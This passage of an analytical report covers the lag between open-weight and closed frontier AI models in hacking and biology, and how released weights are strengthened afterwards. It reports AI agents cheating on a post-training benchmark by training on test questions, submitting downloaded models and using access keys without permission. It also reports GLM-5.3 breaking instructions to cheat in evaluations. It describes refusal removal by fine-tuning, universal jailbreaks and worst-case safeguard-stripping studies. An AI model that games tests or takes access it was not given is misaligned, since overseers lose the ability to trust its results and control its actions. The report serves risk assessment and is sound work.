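| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

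These are the developers' advertised prices. The institute ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. At the advertised prices, $85 buys one attempt with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro gets less far in each. On general tests, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that GLM-5.2 costs $0.47 per task on its highest setting, and that it can cost as little as a quarter as much as comparable closed models.

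### Seven lags for one model

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, as Artificial Analysis does, and assumes that a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, as UK AISI also found on its short tasks. In overall ability, it matched GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

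Two other comparisons used general tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* is a web page that looks up each open-weight model's closest closed match on the Artificial Analysis index, and SemiAnalysis ran its own set of coding, web research and office tasks. Together with the developer's own claim, they give GLM-5.2 seven different lags:

| Source and test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
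|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| SemiAnalysis, tasks for agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

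CAISI disputes the first row. On a software test that CAISI wrote but never published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, let alone Opus 4.7.

### Newer open-weight models

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The most serious result on ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws, is running commands of the model's choice on the target. The leading models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

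K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Average scores understate the danger K3 poses, because an attacker who fails can often try again. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than K3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks entirely by itself, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They write that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry's outside estimate from mid-October is similar, at six to seven months. Six to seven months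 before mid-October is March or April, and Mythos Preview came out in April, so the two figures may differ only because they were counted from different dates.

In the newest measurement, from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro's weights were published in November, a lag of about five months. The institute concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while the level of hacking ability that anyone can download has risen. On Raschka's general index, K3.1 Pro was only two months behind when its weights came out.

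### Why the figures differ

The measured gap probably depends most on the choice of tasks. Z.ai published its own results for GLM-5.3 in August, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists them beside those of Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so there was no lag. On ExploitBench, which requires the model to turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Someone citing only one of these tests could truthfully describe GLM-5.3 as either level with the leaders or well behind them.

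Open-weight models also tend to fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind on the general index, five months behind on UK AISI's short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on the simulated network. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. In a long task, one failure can block everything that follows, so a small weakness at each step adds up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 32 steps in a row 72% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 19% of the time.

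Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out a model's best performance, can make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI used a special instruction from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Many testers also run open-weight models through hosting companies, whose software sometimes has unnoticed faults that make the answers worse. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights, running them on its own machines and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

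In their main tests of hacking ability, CAISI and UK AISI left the open-weight models' trained refusals in place. But CAISI switched off the leading closed models' external filters, as in the Kimi K3 tests, which gives those models an advantage they don't have when ordinary customers use them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and spend months adapting it to one purpose, and no published estimate of the lag accounts for that.

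Training aimed at benchmarks, or standard tests, can make the gap look smaller than it is. A developer who knows a public benchmark can build practice tasks that closely resemble it, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models* found open-weight models four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 91.4% on GPQA, a public set of science questions, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8, but it scored only 41.7% on CAISI's unpublished software test, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

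That comparison also has weaknesses. Testers often use outside hosts to keep private questions secret, so the hosts' faults may account for some of the longer lag. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised the closed models' scores. GPQA is so easy for current models that they all score about 90%, so it can't show a gap. But SemiAnalysis noticed something similar in daily use, where its staff preferred to work with Claude Fable 5 even though Kimi K3 had scored higher on the firm's tests.

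A model can also raise its score by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in some evaluations, though the model successfully carried out multistage attacks in others.

Finally, a lag based on release dates leaves out the time that closed models spend inside the lab after training. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. SemiAnalysis supposes that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable 5. If a closed model is released 114 days after its training ends, and an open-weight model matches it 64 days after that, the lag from the end of training is 178 days. This longer figure is the actual distance between the frontier and the high-water mark, because the frontier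 includes unreleased models. Delays by open-weight developers need no correction, because a model doesn't raise the high-water mark until people can get it.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and then held steady. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argued in July that the general gap had fallen to three to five months from six to nine, though the earlier figure is disputed. But Epoch AI's average rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since R1 came out in January 2025.

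The evidence supports little more than a lag of several months that varies from one release to the next. SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim, that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. It counts 8.5 months for them to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which it treats as the start of the era of agents. But the 8.5 months end with an improved version of R1 from May 2025. Under the threshold method, the original R1 counts as a match after 4.3 months, and by that count open-weight models have not become any faster at catching up.

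### Biology

Very few comparable measurements exist for biology, even though biological weapons are among the main reasons for worrying about open-weight models. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But the test records only whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives. Because it doesn't check whether the answers are correct, it measures safeguards rather than ability.

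The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an estimate from SaferAI, a nonprofit, that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Those models were only two months older than GLM-5.2, so the estimate is too imprecise to compare with the other estimates for hacking. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. These scores offer some indirect evidence, but solving written problems is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work.

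The lag in hacking is a poor guide to the lag in biology, for which figures are missing. Filters on closed models may keep dangerous biology out of the open models distilled from them, which would lengthen the lag, while small biological tools may have no lag.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Let C(t) be the best closed model's score at time t. If open-weight models are always L months behind, their score is C(t − L), and the gap in capability is

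G(t) = C(t) − C(t − L).

This is roughly L multiplied by the number of points that the leaders gain each month. If the leaders speed up, the gap grows although the lag stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model starts at 100 points, gains one point a month for a year and then three points a month, while open-weight models follow exactly six months behind:

| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Lag |
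|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 130 | 112 | 18 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 148 | 130 | 18 points | 6 months |

The capability gap has tripled while the lag in time has stayed the same, so reporting only the lag would hide the change. Progress in open-weight models also speeds up, but half a year later than in the leading closed models.

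The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a study that measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, in human working time, and puts open-weight models 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. This length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. A 5.7-month lag would let the closed models handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open-weight models could at the slower rate, and twice as long at the faster one.

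Sudden jumps have the same effect. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking, but CAISI gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which had appeared in April. UK AISI warned at the time that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. They did so quickly, if Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August is comparable with CAISI's, but by then the leading closed models had reached 78%.

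Governments use the lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare, but a short lag doesn't by itself mean a model is dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind two years later. K3 is the more worrying release despite its longer lag, because it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended company network without human help. Llama had caught up with a model from the spring of 2024, when even the leading models could do far less.

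An open-weight model can still be dangerous when it trails the leading closed models by months. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3, which trailed by six to seven months in October 2026, produced working Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each.

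## What can be done to a model once its weights are public

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with chosen security partners before publishing the weights in the summer of 2026. During that time, it could still have retrained the model or decided to keep it closed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

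A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it can't replace the copies people already have, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

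### Safeguards that never improve

Trained refusals are the only safeguard on a closed model that would remain if its weights were public, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that they are often easy to reverse. When the institute tested recent open-weight models, their safeguards barely hindered the tests, apart from occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some models have few refusals to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. SaferAI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind Opus 4.7 at hacking therefore can't come from a complete run of that benchmark on both models. The difference in refusals matters a good deal for casual users, who use a model as released,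 but less for a determined attacker, who could have removed any refusals Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2.

Fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a model's safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards survive modification, cites research in which very little further training suppressed a model's refusals. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Yet developers often test only their original model, not the versions other people will make from it.

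One explanation is that refusal training changes very little inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If so, a model that refuses to explain something dangerous still has the knowledge to explain it, and a little more training removes the refusal.

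A published model's refusals grow weaker in practice, even though its weights stay the same, because people learn more ways around them and the developer cannot respond. In August 2024, one research group published TAR, a method meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning. By December, another group had published a study of how durable such safeguards were. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that study and a later one found that TAR did not withstand fine-tuning well and noticeably worsened the model's writing, which is partly why they left it out of their own experiments. A company that had relied on TAR for an open-weight release in August could not have replaced it in December.

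### Old closed models

A closed model's safeguards can also have many weaknesses. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai tested two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are forms of request that get past the safeguards on many topics. But xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses on their own machines, and customers can't refuse the fix. A developer can also give a closed model a filter invented after its release, or switch the model off.

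A developer might not use these powers. Companies often keep old versions online for customers who have built products on them, and each of those versions needs the new filter. If a developer protects only its newest model, attackers can use an older one that is still good enough for their purpose.

Developers can also lose control of a closed model. Whoever holds stolen weights can use them as if they had been published. Resold access is a milder problem, in which someone opens an account and sells its use to people the developer would have turned away. The developer's filters still apply to those people's requests, but a ban applies to the reseller, who can open another account. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a supervised service. They screen the training data, but *TamperBench* cites work in which researchers used innocent-looking data to train harmful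 behaviour into a model despite the screening. The developer can still delete the altered model once it notices.

### Teaching an old model to reason

The operation that removes refusals can also add ability. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which solved hard problems better than earlier models by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Meta could not have tested Llama as a reasoning model in July, because no method for turning it into one was public.

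Soon after o1-preview came out, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, expected that some developer, most likely Meta with Llama 4, would publish a larger model before people outside the leading laboratories could cheaply train it to reason. Testers would therefore examine the model without that training and find it about as safe as its predecessors. A few months later the method would be public, and the same model, once trained with it, might cross every danger threshold the testers had checked. Nesov concluded that such releases "won't be informed decisions", even if the developer acted on honest test results.

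The argument assumes only that a later technique can add a lot to a finished model and that nobody can recall the weights. The second assumption is hardly in doubt for a popular model, so the argument depends on the first.

Nesov wrote in 2025 that people could now turn Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model extremely cheaply, with just 1,000 worked examples, and that this had been impossible when Meta released it. His evidence was an experiment in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the simplest recipe that would produce strong reasoning. The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about a thirteenth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

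They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then drew 1,000 of the remaining questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

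| Model | Examples used to teach reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None reported | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| 32-billion-weight student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | Not disclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

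The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from eight for the original. It beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests but scored well below it on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the worked answers in the training set were correct. A thousand examples with so many errors can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so it more likely learned to make better use of what it already knew. That fits Jain's account of fine-tuning as a thin layer over existing capabilities.

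The figure of 1,000 examples also understates the work involved. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions at random, only for variety, or only for length, AIME scores fell by about 30 points on average. And every example came from a reasoning model that Google had already paid to train. No such model was open to the public in July 2024, which supports Nesov's point about timing.

If the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same training on Llama would have taken roughly 90 chip-hours and cost less than $200 at the same price. The actual cost would be higher because a model of that size has to run across many chips at once, but "extremely cheaply" seems a fair description of a bare attempt.

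People who wanted a good result spent far more. Teknium, Jin and colleagues turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model and published the weights (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). They used about five million examples, 3.5 million of them with written-out reasoning, and 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200s. That is a little over two weeks on their 192 chips, and would cost nearly $290,000 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour.

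NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes an even more thorough conversion. NVIDIA cut the 405-billion-weight Llama down to 253 billion weights and recovered lost performance by training it on another 153 billion tokens. It then fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, and finished with reinforcement learning. The result, LN-Ultra, outperformed R1 and ran on a single server with eight H100s. In April 2025, nine months after Meta released the 405-billion-weight model, Artificial Analysis ranked LN-Ultra the most capable open model.

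NVIDIA also found that small data sets have limits. They may be enough for mathematics, but programming scores kept improving as the company increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000, with no sign of levelling off. Nesov was therefore right that a later technique could transform the old weights, but he overestimated how far 1,000 examples would go. The high-water mark rose for hobbyists, who could have made Llama better at mathematics, but it rose further for companies and well-funded groups, because only they could have made an all-round reasoning model.

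Neither conversion is known to have produced anything dangerous, and Nesov never thought that models of Llama's generation were dangerous. He also accepted that R1 removed the urgency from his example, because R1 was also public and much cheaper to run. An old model adds little danger when a better one is equally easy to get. But whoever published the better one also had to decide without knowing what techniques would come next.

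Nesov's own remedy was to judge open-weight models by their training computation and their perplexity, which expresses pretraining loss on a different scale. Anthropic's figures give this idea some support, since GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss although o1 is much more capable. Testing GPT-4o's abilities in the summer of 2024 would have missed most of what reasoning training could add, while its loss would have been a fair guide to it. But loss doesn't show which abilities a model might gain or whether any are dangerous, so a rule based on it would also catch many harmless models.

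### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can at least try the techniques that already exist. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests, because those figures describe only the version the developer releases. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then measured the result.

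They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment for reinforcement learning and at least a million dollars to spend on chip time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero and left its general scores intact. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

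The main comparison was between the altered gpt-oss and OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

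Training the model for hacking made almost no difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures had little to do with security and came from the model managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working.

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple. They also fine-tuned only their own model and compared it with other open-weight models as released, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

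The study improved on counting refusals because it replaced the weakest technique with the best ones a leading laboratory had in the summer of 2025. It could show that a well-equipped attacker of that year would fall short of a given level, but it could not establish the most that later attackers could do. A worst-case test can only leave a margin for future techniques, and in biology the margin was thin, because the altered model was close to o3 and OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High".

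The hacking result looked safer at the time but has held up less well. Bad time management and clumsy use of tools are general faults, and developers have since worked hard to train them away. For example, GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from fine-tuning, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 two months later. Even if the two figures are only roughly comparable, fine-tuning for hacking can now achieve much more than it did for OpenAI.

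A second reason for releasing gpt-oss was that other open-weight models already came close to it on most biology tests. This argument is about marginal risk, which is how much one release adds to what people can already get. Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out a flaw in it. If each new open-weight model is three points more dangerous than the best one before it, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the level has risen by 30 points without anyone having decided that it should. They recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, and warned that at the current pace even small open models might eventually reach "High".

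### AI agents that do the training

OpenAI's imaginary attacker had to understand reinforcement learning. That requirement is becoming less important because AI agents can now do some of the work of training a model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small open-weight base model, which had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise its score on a test. The agents got no training data or starter code, so they had to find data on the web, write the training program, run it and fix what went wrong.

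In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at writing short programs. Its first attempt used about 200,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing file and trained the model again, and Gemma's score rose from zero to 37.3%. Running Claude cost $4.62, plus at most $30 for the chip.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across four base models and seven tests. The untouched base models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own tuned versions scored 51.1%. Part of the improvement was superficial, since the base models often failed only because they didn't answer in the required format. The base models scored 18.1% without further training when the researchers first showed them a few sample answers.

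Agents did best on narrow targets. One brought Gemma 3 4B to 89% at calling software functions correctly, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. Google wanted a model that could do many things, whereas the agent tuned it for only one. An attacker who wants a single harmful skill from an old model is in a position more like the agent's, because they don't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

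The agents sometimes cheated. Some trained on the test questions or submitted an already tuned model they had downloaded, and some generated data using access keys they had found and had no permission to use. When Rank and colleagues detected cheating, they assigned the score of the unmodified base model, but cheating still makes results on such tests harder to trust.

The newest results, from November 2026, are higher. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran several models on an updated version of the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36, GLM-5.2 scored 29.52 and GPT-5.5 scored 27.80. These agents had a helpful scaffold and data sets downloaded in advance, and worked on a slower chip, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from March.

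In an experiment that matters more for old models, Gao and colleagues next fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on records of leading models training other models. To make the records, they built 281 practice tasks from published research, recorded the leading models working on them, and kept the 324 best sessions. Fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's score from 13.08 to 29.95, about level with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. At half a byte per weight, a model of that size takes up less than 18 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card.

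Nesov had predicted that once frontier models could do AI research, people would be able to pass the ability on to open-weight models by fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues passed on one part of that ability, and their agents worked only on models with up to about four billion weights. Their result doesn't show that a gaming computer can now retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro. But part of the cost of using a technique is paying people who know how to use it, and for small models and narrow skills that part is falling quickly.

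In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to PostTrainBench by predicting that within two years AI models would be able to take an objective, find a suitable open-weight model and improve it for that objective without human help. In the experiments so far, people still choose the model and the objective.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

If refusals are a thin layer over knowledge that remains in the model, a sturdier defence is never to teach the model that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed.

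The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms, and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small language model then selected which of the rest to discard. Both stages together used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about one document in twelve.

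To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge matched the unfiltered model's.

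The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps (each a single adjustment of the weights), and the models still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, applied after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not undo the protection from filtering either, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

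This was the best result anyone had achieved for an open-weight safeguard at the time, but the attack was modest. It took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least ten thousand times as much to spend. The comparison is a little unfair, because a larger model would cost more to attack and good data on dangerous biology is hard for an amateur to assemble. Still, filtering seems to make the missing knowledge harder to obtain without putting it out of reach.

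Light filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology data sets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. O'Brien and colleagues filtered far more thoroughly, but they used much smaller models trained on far less text. A large model may be able to infer some of the missing material from the ordinary science in its training data, and these experiments can't show how often that would happen.

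Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Building a biological weapon depends in large part on specific knowledge that few people need for anything else. Hacking depends mostly on a good understanding of how software works, and removing that would ruin the model's ability to program. The open-weight models that currently cause the most concern, such as GLM-5.3, are dangerous mainly because of their skill with software.

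Researchers have looked for something stronger than deletion. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct the model's errors as well as fill its gaps. It didn't work, and in many cases the false documents raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models what form such questions usually take. *DETER* (2026) instead suppresses unwanted capabilities during pretraining. All of these methods have to start before a model is finished, so they can't change models that people have already downloaded.

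The most obvious weakness of filtering is that a model can use facts it never learned if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tested. They note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. That is truer of a single fact than of a long project, where a model can read hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together. A filtered model with a search tool can recover much of what its developer left out, without being retrained.

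## How tools, scaffolds and more computation strengthen an old model

A search tool is one of several additions that can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" and sort them by source in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Inference gain is the improvement that comes from using more computation while a model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, is generally weaker than Google's Gemini 3 but beat it on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

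Systems gain comes from what people build around a model or add to it after its standard training, such as tools, carefully written prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 this system, Big Sleep, became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

Asset gain comes from something the model's developer and testers never had. For example, a government might connect a model to its secret list of software flaws or its unpublished data on pathogens.

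The gains often occur together. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws needs tools for reading and running code, and enough computation to test many possibilities. Asset gain raises the high-water mark only for the few who hold the asset, while the other gains are open to far more people. Experts may take months to design a scaffold, but once somebody publishes it, others can copy it for free.

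### Converting a gain into training compute

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten extra points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the gains from different techniques into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and a technique then raises its score to p*. Let C′ be the computation the developer would have needed to train a model that scores p* without the technique. Then

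CEG = C′ / C.

OpenAI trained several sizes of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the training computation was proportional to the number of weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the version with 6.7 billion weights did better with a few solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion weights did with none. The examples therefore helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. On two other tests, they helped only about as much as a twofold increase.

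Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for more than a dozen techniques, including these:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | More than 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
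| A calculator, search engine and other tools | 1 (no gain) to more than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold for programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks one of 100 answers | More than 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 to more than 67 | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning they required usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

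LATS, the agent scaffold in the table, enabled GPT-3.5 to outperform its successor, GPT-4, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, when GPT-4 had only a few solved examples to work from. LATS explores a tree of possible programs, tests them and uses the results to guide the search. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5. But LATS needs about 80 times as much computation per task as a single call to the model, because it considers five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option (5 × 8 × 2 = 80).

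These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the scores from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had a reason to choose favourable tests. Some of the large models in the comparisons had too little training for their size, which made them easier to beat. One of these was Google's PaLM-540B, which was used to calculate the figure for step-by-step reasoning, and a check with newer models gave much smaller gains. A high figure can also simply mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. The measure also does not work for tasks that no model can do unaided, such as operating laboratory equipment.

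The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode used six techniques that raised a small model's score from 6.7% to 12.2%, but when the developers added them one at a time, three slightly lowered it.

Applying the figures to models from 2026 is even harder, because developers now build many of these techniques into a model before release. A model that already reasons step by step gains little from being told to do so. Someone with a copy of Llama 2, from 2023, could still get most of the gains, but this wouldn't raise the high-water mark, because much better models are now free to download.

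Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 estimates as evidence that asset gain could be large, since specialised data can apparently improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation. This probably refers to the cleaned scientific papers, for which Davidson and colleagues calculated a 1,700-fold gain on one mathematics test. But they got that number by extending a fitted line, a method that gave some results they thought implausibly high. Comparing the models directly shows only that the gain was more than 67-fold. The papers also weren't secret, so the example is little evidence of what classified data would add.

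### Reasoning for longer, trying again and checking

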